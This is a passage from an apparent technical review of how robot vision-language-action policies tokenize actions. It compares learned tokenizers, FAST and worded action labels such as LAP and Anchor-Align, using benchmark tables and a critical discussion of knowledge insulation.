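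Li and colleagues then repeated the test on tokens from binning, from FAST and from a VQ-VAE, a neural network that learns its own tokens by reconstructing movements. They measured compression in bits per time step,

K log₂ V / T

for K tokens from a vocabulary of V symbols covering T steps. Seven tokens from a vocabulary of 256 for eight steps give 7 × 8 / 8 = 7 bits per step. All three kinds of token contained less usable verb information than the continuous trajectory, and the gap generally widened as compression increased. The table gives classification results in percent for one configuration of each.

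| Representation | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous trajectory | 58.0 | 53.0 |
| Binning, 256 bins | 50.7 | 43.1 |
| FAST, vocabulary of 256 | 51.1 | 34.8 |
| VQ-VAE | 52.7 | 34.8 |

Macro-F1 gives every verb equal weight, while accuracy depends mostly on "move" and "put", which make up 65% of the episodes. FAST and the VQ-VAE scored much lower than binning on macro-F1, so they did worse mainly on the rarer verbs.

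Some of the ten-point drop in macro-F1 probably comes from how the tokens represent commands rather than from lost information. Using 256 bins shifts each number in a command by at most about 0.2% of its range, which can hardly turn a "fold" into a "sweep". The classifier had to learn from examples that bins 127 and 128 are close together, whereas the continuous numbers already show it. A backbone trained on such tokens has to learn this too.

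### SALT: tokens that must reveal the instruction

Li and colleagues' remedy, SALT, is a learned tokenizer that uses residual quantization. An encoder turns a chunk into a vector, and the nearest vector in a fixed list, or codebook, gives the first token. A second codebook encodes the remainder, and each later codebook encodes what is still left. For example, if the encoder produces (0.9, 0.4) and the nearest entry in the first codebook is (1, 0), the remainder is (−0.1, 0.4). If the nearest entry in the second codebook is (0, 0.5), the two tokens together represent (1, 0.5). The first levels therefore tend to encode the broad shape of a movement and the later ones its details.

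Developers usually train such a quantizer only to reproduce movements, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FASTer*, did. SALT adds a language term to the loss:

L = L_recon + L_VQ + λ L_align

L_recon penalises errors in the decoded movement, and L_VQ keeps the encoder's vectors close to the codebook entries. For L_align, Li and colleagues feed the quantized vectors of a whole episode into a language model as if they were word vectors, add a short prompt, and compute the cross-entropy of the episode's instruction. The language model is frozen, so training can lower L_align mainly by changing the tokenizer. They discard the language model after training the tokenizer.

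The experiment compared SALT with FAST and with a VQ-VAE that has SALT's architecture but no language term. Each policy had a backbone of 0.5 billion parameters and trained for 15,000 steps on BridgeV2, with about seven tokens per eight-step action chunk. The table gives success rates in percent on SimplerEnv, a simulation of real robot set-ups, with 24 attempts per task.

| Task | FAST | VQ-VAE | SALT |
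|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon on towel | 54.2 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Carrot on plate | 29.2 | 45.8 | 62.5 |
| Stack blocks | 20.8 | 33.3 | 70.8 |
| Eggplant in basket | 20.8 | 33.3 | 79.2 |
| Average | 31.2 | 42.7 | 71.9 |

SALT's average is 29 points higher than the VQ-VAE's, with a 95% margin of about 13 points. That margin accounts for the limited number of attempts but not for variation between training runs. More accurate decoding does not explain the lead, since SALT's reconstruction error was slightly higher (0.088 against 0.080).

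Better discrimination between verbs probably doesn't explain the improvement in control either. Macro-F1 rose only from 37.3 to 39.1, still far below the 53.0 for continuous trajectories, and three of the four test instructions use the verb "put". Li and colleagues acknowledge they have not established how the language term improves control. It may group chunks that serve the same purpose, which would make the tokens easier to predict from the scene.

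Some SALT tokens almost have a meaning in words. Episodes labelled "flip" accounted for 98% of one token's uses. Another token appeared mostly in "turn" episodes but also for "lever vertical to front", which describes the same action without the verb. If vocabulary projection of a hidden state returned such a token, a reader could name it approximately, which is rarely possible with FAST tokens.

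These policies have no insulated expert, so the robot carries out the decoded tokens, and the results depend on how well SALT encodes commands as well as how well it serves as a training target. *ActionCodec2* shows how much the encoding of commands can matter. Its tokenizer has no language or vision objective, but it corrects accumulated errors at each step. On the same backbone, it outperformed FAST and two tokenizers trained with language or vision alignment, ActionCodec and X-Tokenizer, reaching 93.8% on SimplerEnv. FAST reproduces single LIBERO actions to within a millimetre, but the errors add up to about 40 millimetres over an episode. That drift never reaches the robot in an insulated policy, so a tokenizer ranking based on decoded tokens may not hold.

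### Replacing FAST in Wall-OSS-0.5

The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* compares two action tokenizers. X Square Robot trained the policy twice from the same vision-language model, once with FAST and once with a residual quantizer. It had trained the quantizer to reproduce movements, match the visual features of a vision-language model and predict the next camera frame. The rest of the policy's training was the same, and in both cases the robot executed the expert's continuous output rather than the tokens.

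With the new tokens, average progress on four real-robot tasks rose from 29.3% to 48.1%, and every task improved. Accuracy on a question-answering test rose from 75.7% to 77.5%. Because the attention mask hides the action tokens from the expert, changing the tokenizer could affect the robot's movement only through the backbone. This is the most direct evidence that the content of the tokens reaches the expert through the backbone's features. Driess and colleagues' comparison of FAST with binning also supports this conclusion.

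But Wall-OSS-0.5 is a coupled policy, so the expert's gradient also trained the backbone in both runs. Better tokens might have helped partly by making that gradient more useful. The two tokenizers could also differ in stability and the number of tokens per chunk, so the swap alone doesn't show which property mattered.

Kang and colleagues, also at X Square Robot, come closer to an answer. On an earlier Wall-OSS policy, they compared FAST with two residual quantizers of the same architecture. One learned only to reproduce movements. The other, X-Tokenizer, had three additional objectives:

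- A small network had to fill in masked first-level tokens from the tokens around them.
- The encoder's vectors had to match features that a frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B computed from the images and the instruction.
- The quantized vectors had to predict that model's features for the next camera frame.

The table gives accuracy on questions that ask the model to point at something in an image, and average progress on seven real-robot tasks, both in percent.

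| Tokens in the backbone's loss | Pointing questions | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| FAST | 75.7 | 73.0 |
| Residual quantizer, reconstruction only | 79.4 | 69.1 |
| X-Tokenizer | 85.9 | 77.4 |

The residual structure alone improved the answers but not the robot's performance. Adding the three objectives improved the answers by 6.5 points and the robot's performance by 8.3. Each task had only ten attempts, so differences of a few points in task progress could be due to chance.

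X-Tokenizer had better results on both measures even though its tokens described the movement less accurately, with a reconstruction error 17% higher than FAST's. This is possible because the expert learns the exact commands from its own loss.

The improvement in pointing is relevant to the question of motor codes. The policy's backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, is a smaller relative of the model that supplied the features for alignment, so its training targets partly reflect distinctions it may already represent. Learning to predict these targets may therefore require less change to its features than learning to predict FAST tokens would. Kang and colleagues did not examine the backbone's hidden states, so this is an inference from its answers.

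One test measured how much of a movement the vision-language features contain by feeding them into the quantizer in place of the encoded action and decoding the result. The decoded movement had nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.95 on each task, compared with about 0.99 for the encoded action. It was less accurate in detail, especially for plugging things in and pressing buttons. General visual features thus seem to specify the broad course of a reach but not its fine geometry. However, the features came from images taken during the movement, and a policy has to choose its action before those images exist.

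### Learned tokens in an insulated policy

*ActionCodec* also reports results for policies with a stop-gradient. In one, the backbone was trained to predict ActionCodec tokens and a flow-matching expert controlled the robot. This policy succeeded in 94.3% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 95.5% for a policy that decoded the tokens into actions. π0.5, which uses FAST, succeeded in 93.3% when it also started without robot pretraining. The comparison with π0.5 is weak evidence about the tokens because the two policies have different backbones.

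A larger insulated policy, pretrained on 15,000 hours of robot data, succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on DROID tasks without further training, compared with 57.5% for π0.5. The backbones and training data again differed, so the result shows that learned tokens work in a large insulated policy, but not how much of the lead comes from them.

### Whether a discrete interface insulates the backbone by itself

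*Rethinking Causal Action Tokenization with Conditional Annealing in Flow Matching* (2026) introduces the tokenizer CATok and claims that its design provides knowledge insulation without a special attention mask. The backbone predicts a fixed number of tokens, such as 16, and a frozen flow-matching decoder turns them into a continuous movement. The decoder receives neither the images nor the backbone's features.

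During tokenizer training, the decoder receives fewer of the early tokens as the movement emerges from noise. At flow time t, the first ⌊tK⌋ of the K tokens are hidden, so with 16 tokens the decoder receives all of them at t = 0 and only the last eight at t = 0.5. The first tokens can therefore help only while the movement is still mostly noise, so training favors using them to encode its overall shape.

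The resulting tokens have a strong order. When a small model was given only action tokens, its predictions of CATok tokens became more certain as it processed more of the earlier ones, while the certainty of its FAST predictions hardly changed. CATok's developers consider this an advantage for a policy that generates tokens one by one. *ActionCodec* recommends weaker links between tokens, because policies in its tests relied too heavily on earlier tokens and recovered poorly from a wrong one. An insulated expert cannot attend to any action token, so it does not benefit directly from the order.

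When used to control a robot, CATok averaged slightly higher than FAST in simulation, with 95.9% against 95.5% on LIBERO and 49.0% against 46.9% on SimplerEnv. It led by 20 points on each of three sets of real-robot tasks.

The backbone is insulated because only discrete tokens connect it to the frozen decoder, so no gradient from a continuous action loss can reach the backbone. The same is true of OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which turn tokens into movements with fixed formulas. Yet tests by Kachaev and colleagues and by Aissi and colleagues showed that both models lost much of their base models' ability to use language.

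The claim leaves out the action-token loss itself. CATok's cross-entropy loss on action tokens updates the whole backbone, and the stated training loss has no term for captions or questions that might preserve the backbone's language ability. The paper cites Driess and colleagues for the benefit to instruction following, but their full recipe included such data. CATok's main experiments measure task success, which cannot show whether the backbone still answers questions as its base model did.

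A discrete interface may even make the backbone's language ability harder to protect. In a knowledge-insulated policy, a developer can reduce the weight of the action-token loss and still train the action expert at full strength. With CATok, the backbone learns to control the robot only through that loss, so reducing its weight to preserve language would also weaken control training.

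## Using words instead of codes as the discrete target

Learned tokenizers such as SALT bring action tokens closer to language, but the backbone still has to learn what each token means. A developer can instead keep the cross-entropy loss and write its target in ordinary words, such as "move left 5 cm". The pretrained backbone already associates "left" with images and instructions, so training can use those associations, and the vocabulary needs no new entries. Hancock and colleagues note in their study of gradient routing that developers have to determine by experiment which discrete target works in a given domain. Several experiments now compare words with codes for robot arms.

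### How LAP describes a movement

Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, trained an insulated policy on such descriptions. LAP stands for Language-Action Pre-training. A fixed program turns each action chunk into clauses that follow one template:

⟨verb⟩ ⟨direction⟩ ⟨magnitude⟩ ⟨unit⟩

"Move" describes a shift of the robot's hand, "tilt" a roll or pitch, and "rotate" a turn about the vertical axis. The program sums the 16 commands in a chunk and describes only the net change, in whole centimetres and degrees. It omits anything that rounds to zero and adds a phrase when the gripper opens or closes.

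Suppose the hand ends a chunk 4.8 cm further forward, 2.1 cm further left and 0.3 cm lower, and has turned 14 degrees clockwise. The label is "move forward 5 cm, move left 2 cm, rotate clockwise 14 degrees", which leaves out the 0.3 cm drop.

"Forward" is a different direction relative to the robot's base than relative to a tilted hand. Half the labels use the base as the frame of reference and half use the hand, and the prompt specifies which. The labels describe the hand's motion rather than the joints', so the same words work for arms with different joints.

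This kind of label also leaves out the path of the movement. If the hand swings out and back within one chunk, the net change is zero and the label omits the swing, whereas FAST records it in the low-frequency coefficients. The word loss therefore does less to train the backbone to form a motor code for the shape of a movement.

### LAP against FAST with insulation in place

The policy, LAP-3B, has the same layout as a knowledge-insulated one, with PaliGemma as the backbone and worded labels in place of FAST tokens.

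Zha and colleagues trained a second policy with the same architecture and data but with FAST tokens as the target, and tuned its learning rate and loss weight separately. A third policy had no discrete action loss. It followed the released π0 code, so the expert's gradient presumably trained its backbone. For all three policies, about 85% of the training examples came from DROID.

On the DROID robot, LAP-3B succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than either of the other two policies, which performed similarly to each other. The policies then controlled three robots absent from the training data: a Franka arm with a new gripper and wrist camera, a six-joint YAM arm and a Kinova arm. Each robot had two tasks, with 20 attempts per task. LAP-3B succeeded in over 50% of attempts on average, about twice the rate of the strongest baseline.

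Zha and colleagues also measured errors on recorded data from unseen robots:

| Measure | LAP-3B | FAST target | No discrete action loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of predicted actions | 0.151 | 0.168 | 0.189 |
| Flow-matching loss | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.052 |

The word target reduced action error by only 10% compared with FAST. Even a small improvement in accuracy can determine whether a grasp succeeds, and the FAST policy often moved in a sensible direction but missed the object.

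This is the closest test of how the target's content affects an insulated policy. Unlike in the Wall-OSS-0.5 tokenizer comparison, the expert's gradient did not train the backbone here. The expert also could not read the labels, so the advantage must have reached it through the prefix.

However, the advantage may come from properties of LAP's labels other than their wording. The labels are also coarser than FAST tokens and probably more stable, since a slight change in a movement alters at most one number. *ActionCodec* found that more stable tokens sped up learning even when they had no meaning in language.

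The result also does not show that the words preserved the backbone's language ability. Zha and colleagues suggest that they did, but their experiments measured movement, not general question answering. They also found that internal features, averaged over action-token positions, overlapped more between unseen and training robots under LAP than under FAST. If those positions held the label's words, some overlap is expected because the same words describe every robot, and the expert cannot attend to those words.

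As with FAST tokens, the attention mask limits what the labels can force into the prefix. The last prefix position only has to predict the label's first word, which is usually "move". A later position, hidden from the expert, predicts "left", so the prefix need not contain a vector that projects onto that word.

### The same comparison with human video

*EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a two-armed robot. The policies were again insulated, and were trained on both robot demonstrations and first-person video of people using their hands. One version used labels that described one-second movements in words, another used FAST tokens and a third used tokens from OAT, a learned tokenizer.

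Each version also had a variant trained to write a short rationale before the action target. The rationale explains the next movement in physical terms, for example that the palms are touching the dough and must pull it towards the body. Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, wrote the rationales used for training and was given the correct movement when doing so. The table gives success rates in simulation and average task progress on the real robot, both in percent.

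| Discrete target | Simulation | Simulation, with rationale | Real robot | Real robot, with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 16.4 | 38.3 | 44.5 | 80.1 |
| FAST | 1.6 | 8.7 | 35.2 | 26.1 |
| OAT | 2.7 | 3.4 | 18.0 | 25.6 |

Without rationales, the simulated results clearly favour words, based on 1,400 attempts per policy. The nine-point lead over FAST on the real robot is less certain because it rests on only 52 attempts per policy.

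The rationales helped far more when the action target was also in words. With FAST tokens as the target, the same rationales lowered real-robot progress. *EgoLAP* attributes this to the lack of a semantic link between a rationale and a FAST token. The backbone can use what it learned before robot training to connect "pull towards the body" to "move backward 5 cm", but it has to learn the connection to a FAST token from examples.

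Researchers outside this group have also adopted the worded format. *UniWAM* (2026) uses LAP's descriptions to train the language component of a larger model that also predicts future video.

### Changing only the digits

LAP changes both the symbols and the information they carry, but an ablation in *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) changed only the symbols. The paper's policy, VLM2VLA, is a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model with no action expert. It writes a subtask, then a motion plan such as "move down and slightly forward", and finally a list of commands in decimal numbers. The commands cover the hand's position and the gripper but not rotation.

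Fine-tuning used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + sBA

Here s is a fixed scale, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. The correction can change at most 16 directions in each matrix, which limits how far training can move the model from its starting point.

The ablation replaced the digits 0 to 9 in the commands with ten unused vocabulary entries. It kept the minus signs, decimal points and brackets, as well as the written subtask and plan. The table compares question-answering scores for the original model and the two policies.

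| Benchmark | Gemma 3 | VLM2VLA, ordinary digits | VLM2VLA, unused tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 46.0 | 42.7 | 45.9 |
| TextVQA | 68.9 | 64.9 | 64.2 |
| DocVQA | 80.6 | 78.4 | 74.6 |
| ChartQA | 55.1 | 58.3 | 41.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 50.6 | 43.3 | 44.5 |

Both policies kept most of the original ability, so the fine-tuning method probably protected it more than the choice of symbols did. The largest gap is on ChartQA, which tests chart reading and often requires numerical answers.

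The policies differed more on unfamiliar robot tasks. When told to pick up the item above Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character absent from the robot data, the policy with ordinary digits scored 60% and the one with unused tokens scored 30%. Each policy made 30 attempts, so the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 24 points. The policy with unused tokens also struggled with instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi, although it was competitive on simple, familiar tasks.

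*Actions as Language* interprets this as a possible disconnect between the model's knowledge and the action tokens it learned. If so, the model can still recognise the character in a photograph, but this knowledge does not affect how the arm moves.

The failure could also have started in planning, before the ablated policy produced any command. The paper calls the 60% and 30% figures success rates, but it cites its analysis of the written plans, which gave credit when a plan named the right object. If the ablated policy's plans named the wrong object, training on unfamiliar symbols may have weakened its planning in ways that question-answering benchmarks did not detect. Under either explanation, good benchmark scores did not ensure that the robot could use the knowledge.

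Familiar symbols are not enough for learning control, though. VLM2VLA often predicted negligible movements until its developers merged successive small commands into larger ones. One of LAP's baselines, which wrote commands as plain digits, also collapsed to near-zero movements during large-scale training. A long list of tiny steps seems to be a poor target in any notation, as with binned tokens at high command rates.

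### Anchor-Align's six direction words

Anchor-Align reduces the label to a single word. Dalal and colleagues average the hand's translation over a chunk and skip the chunk if the average is shorter than 0.15 in the units of the action data. Otherwise, the axis and sign of the component with the largest absolute value determine whether the label is "forward", "backward", "left", "right", "up" or "down". If the average is (0.10, 0.42, −0.35) and positive y means left, the label is "left", even though the downward motion is almost as large.

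The policy predicts the word from the hidden state h at the last instruction token. Its scores over the vocabulary are

scores = W_lm W_proj h

where W_lm is the original output matrix, kept frozen, and W_proj is a new matrix that training can change. The loss is the cross-entropy of the correct word. In contrast to LAP, the information about direction has to be present at this position itself. But W_proj can translate it, so h need not express "left" in the form that the original model used.

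Dalal and colleagues used two controls to test whether the words' meanings matter. In one, they permuted the six words, so that a forward movement was labeled "right" and a leftward movement "forward". In the other, they used unrelated words, such as "purple" for forward and "seven" for backward. In both, the policy still had to distinguish the same six directions. The table gives average success in percent on two benchmarks of altered LIBERO tasks.

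| Added losses | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 61.0 | 85.1 |
| Correct direction words only | 65.9 | 88.6 |
| Anchoring only | 68.1 | 87.3 |
| Anchoring and permuted words | 61.4 | 84.9 |
| Anchoring and unrelated words | 63.3 | 85.7 |
| Anchoring and correct words | 71.9 | 90.3 |

Anchoring is the distillation loss that keeps hidden states close to those of a frozen copy. When objects swapped positions, the policy with correct words succeeded in 22.6% of attempts and both controls stayed near zero, so direction classification alone does not explain the gain.

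The controls also did worse than anchoring without any word loss, so wrong words were harmful. On LIBERO-PRO, correct words beat permuted words by 10.5 points but added only 3.8 points to anchoring. The harm plausibly arises because anchoring preserves the original meaning of "left" while the permuted labels conflict with it. The results suggest that W_proj did not fully absorb the permutation, although in principle it could have done so and left the backbone unchanged.

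Anchoring probably also accounts for part of the 22.6%. The LIBERO-PRO score is the average of three tests, so a policy that scores 68.1% must succeed in at least 4.3% of position swaps, even if it never fails the other two. If anchoring alone matched the full method on those two tests, it would succeed in about 11% of position swaps.

Anchor-Align is a coupled policy, so these experiments show that a target word's meaning can affect control, but not how large the effect would be behind a stop-gradient. On the same benchmark, LAP succeeded in 12.4% of position swaps, while Co-training + KI, the small insulated policy with FAST targets, succeeded in none. This agrees with Zha and colleagues' comparison, but it is only a rough check because the two policies may differ in more than their targets.

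### Whether words and movements agree

Dalal and colleagues tested whether Anchor-Align's words match its movements, as they did for Co-training + KI. At moments in LIBERO-PRO runs when the hand kept moving in one main direction for several frames, they asked the backbone a multiple-choice question about the direction of the next movement. They then converted the answer from the camera's viewpoint to the robot's coordinates and compared it with the policy's action.

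Anchor-Align's answer matched its action in 78.4% of cases. Plain fine-tuning (16.8%), the earlier co-trained policy MolmoAct (13.2%), and Co-training + KI were all near chance. Anchor-Align was never trained on this question, so the direction information had become available to ordinary question answering.

Under Anchor-Align, runs in which the language and action outputs agreed more also succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.51. Dalal and colleagues caution that this does not establish that agreement causes success. Both outputs were trained on the same demonstrations, so they could agree because each had separately learned the right direction. Both would then be correct in an easy scene, and could both fail in an unfamiliar one.

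### What coarse labels leave to the expert

Rounding to whole centimetres shifts a position by up to half a centimetre along each axis. *EgoLAP* rounds angles to multiples of five degrees, so an angle can be off by up to 2.5 degrees, which moves the tip of a 10 cm tool by about 4 mm. Anchor-Align's six words carry at most 2.6 bits per chunk. None of these labels records the timing of a movement or the path between its endpoints.

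The labels omit some detail, which an insulated policy's expert has to recover from features that the backbone has for other reasons, such as an accurate representation of where the cup's handle is. The same is true of the detail that FAST rounds away.

The published results do not yet show a clear penalty for using words. LAP-3B was more precise than its FAST counterpart on unseen robots, and it reached 96.8% on LIBERO after fine-tuning. It also learned to hang a roll of tape on a rack with roughly 2.5 times fewer demonstrations than the baselines needed. But Zha and colleagues have not tested tasks that need very fast reactions or extreme precision, and *EgoLAP* warns that one-second summaries may miss the dynamics of rapid, contact-rich manipulation.

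Anchor-Align also improved fine coordination in a task where two arms lift a plate of tomatoes. Just after the grippers closed, the average mismatch between the arms' height changes fell from 1.69 to 0.91 mm, even though each arm's label was only a word such as "up". In that coupled policy, the continuous-action loss could train the backbone on the detail that the words omit.

The backbone can produce a correct label even if the expert doesn't use the feature behind it. The expert might take the direction from the cup's position in the image while the backbone derives the word separately. One could test this directly by changing the prefix feature for "left" and checking whether the label and the movement both switch.

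A reinforcement learning experiment in *EgoLAP* comes closer to such a test. The backbone generated worded labels, and training rewarded those that came closer to the demonstrated movement. Although the action expert and image encoder stayed frozen, success in simulation rose, by 19.4% in the best variant. The improvement must have come from changes in the prefix. Those changes might have strengthened the features behind the words or adapted the backbone more generally to the new training scenes.
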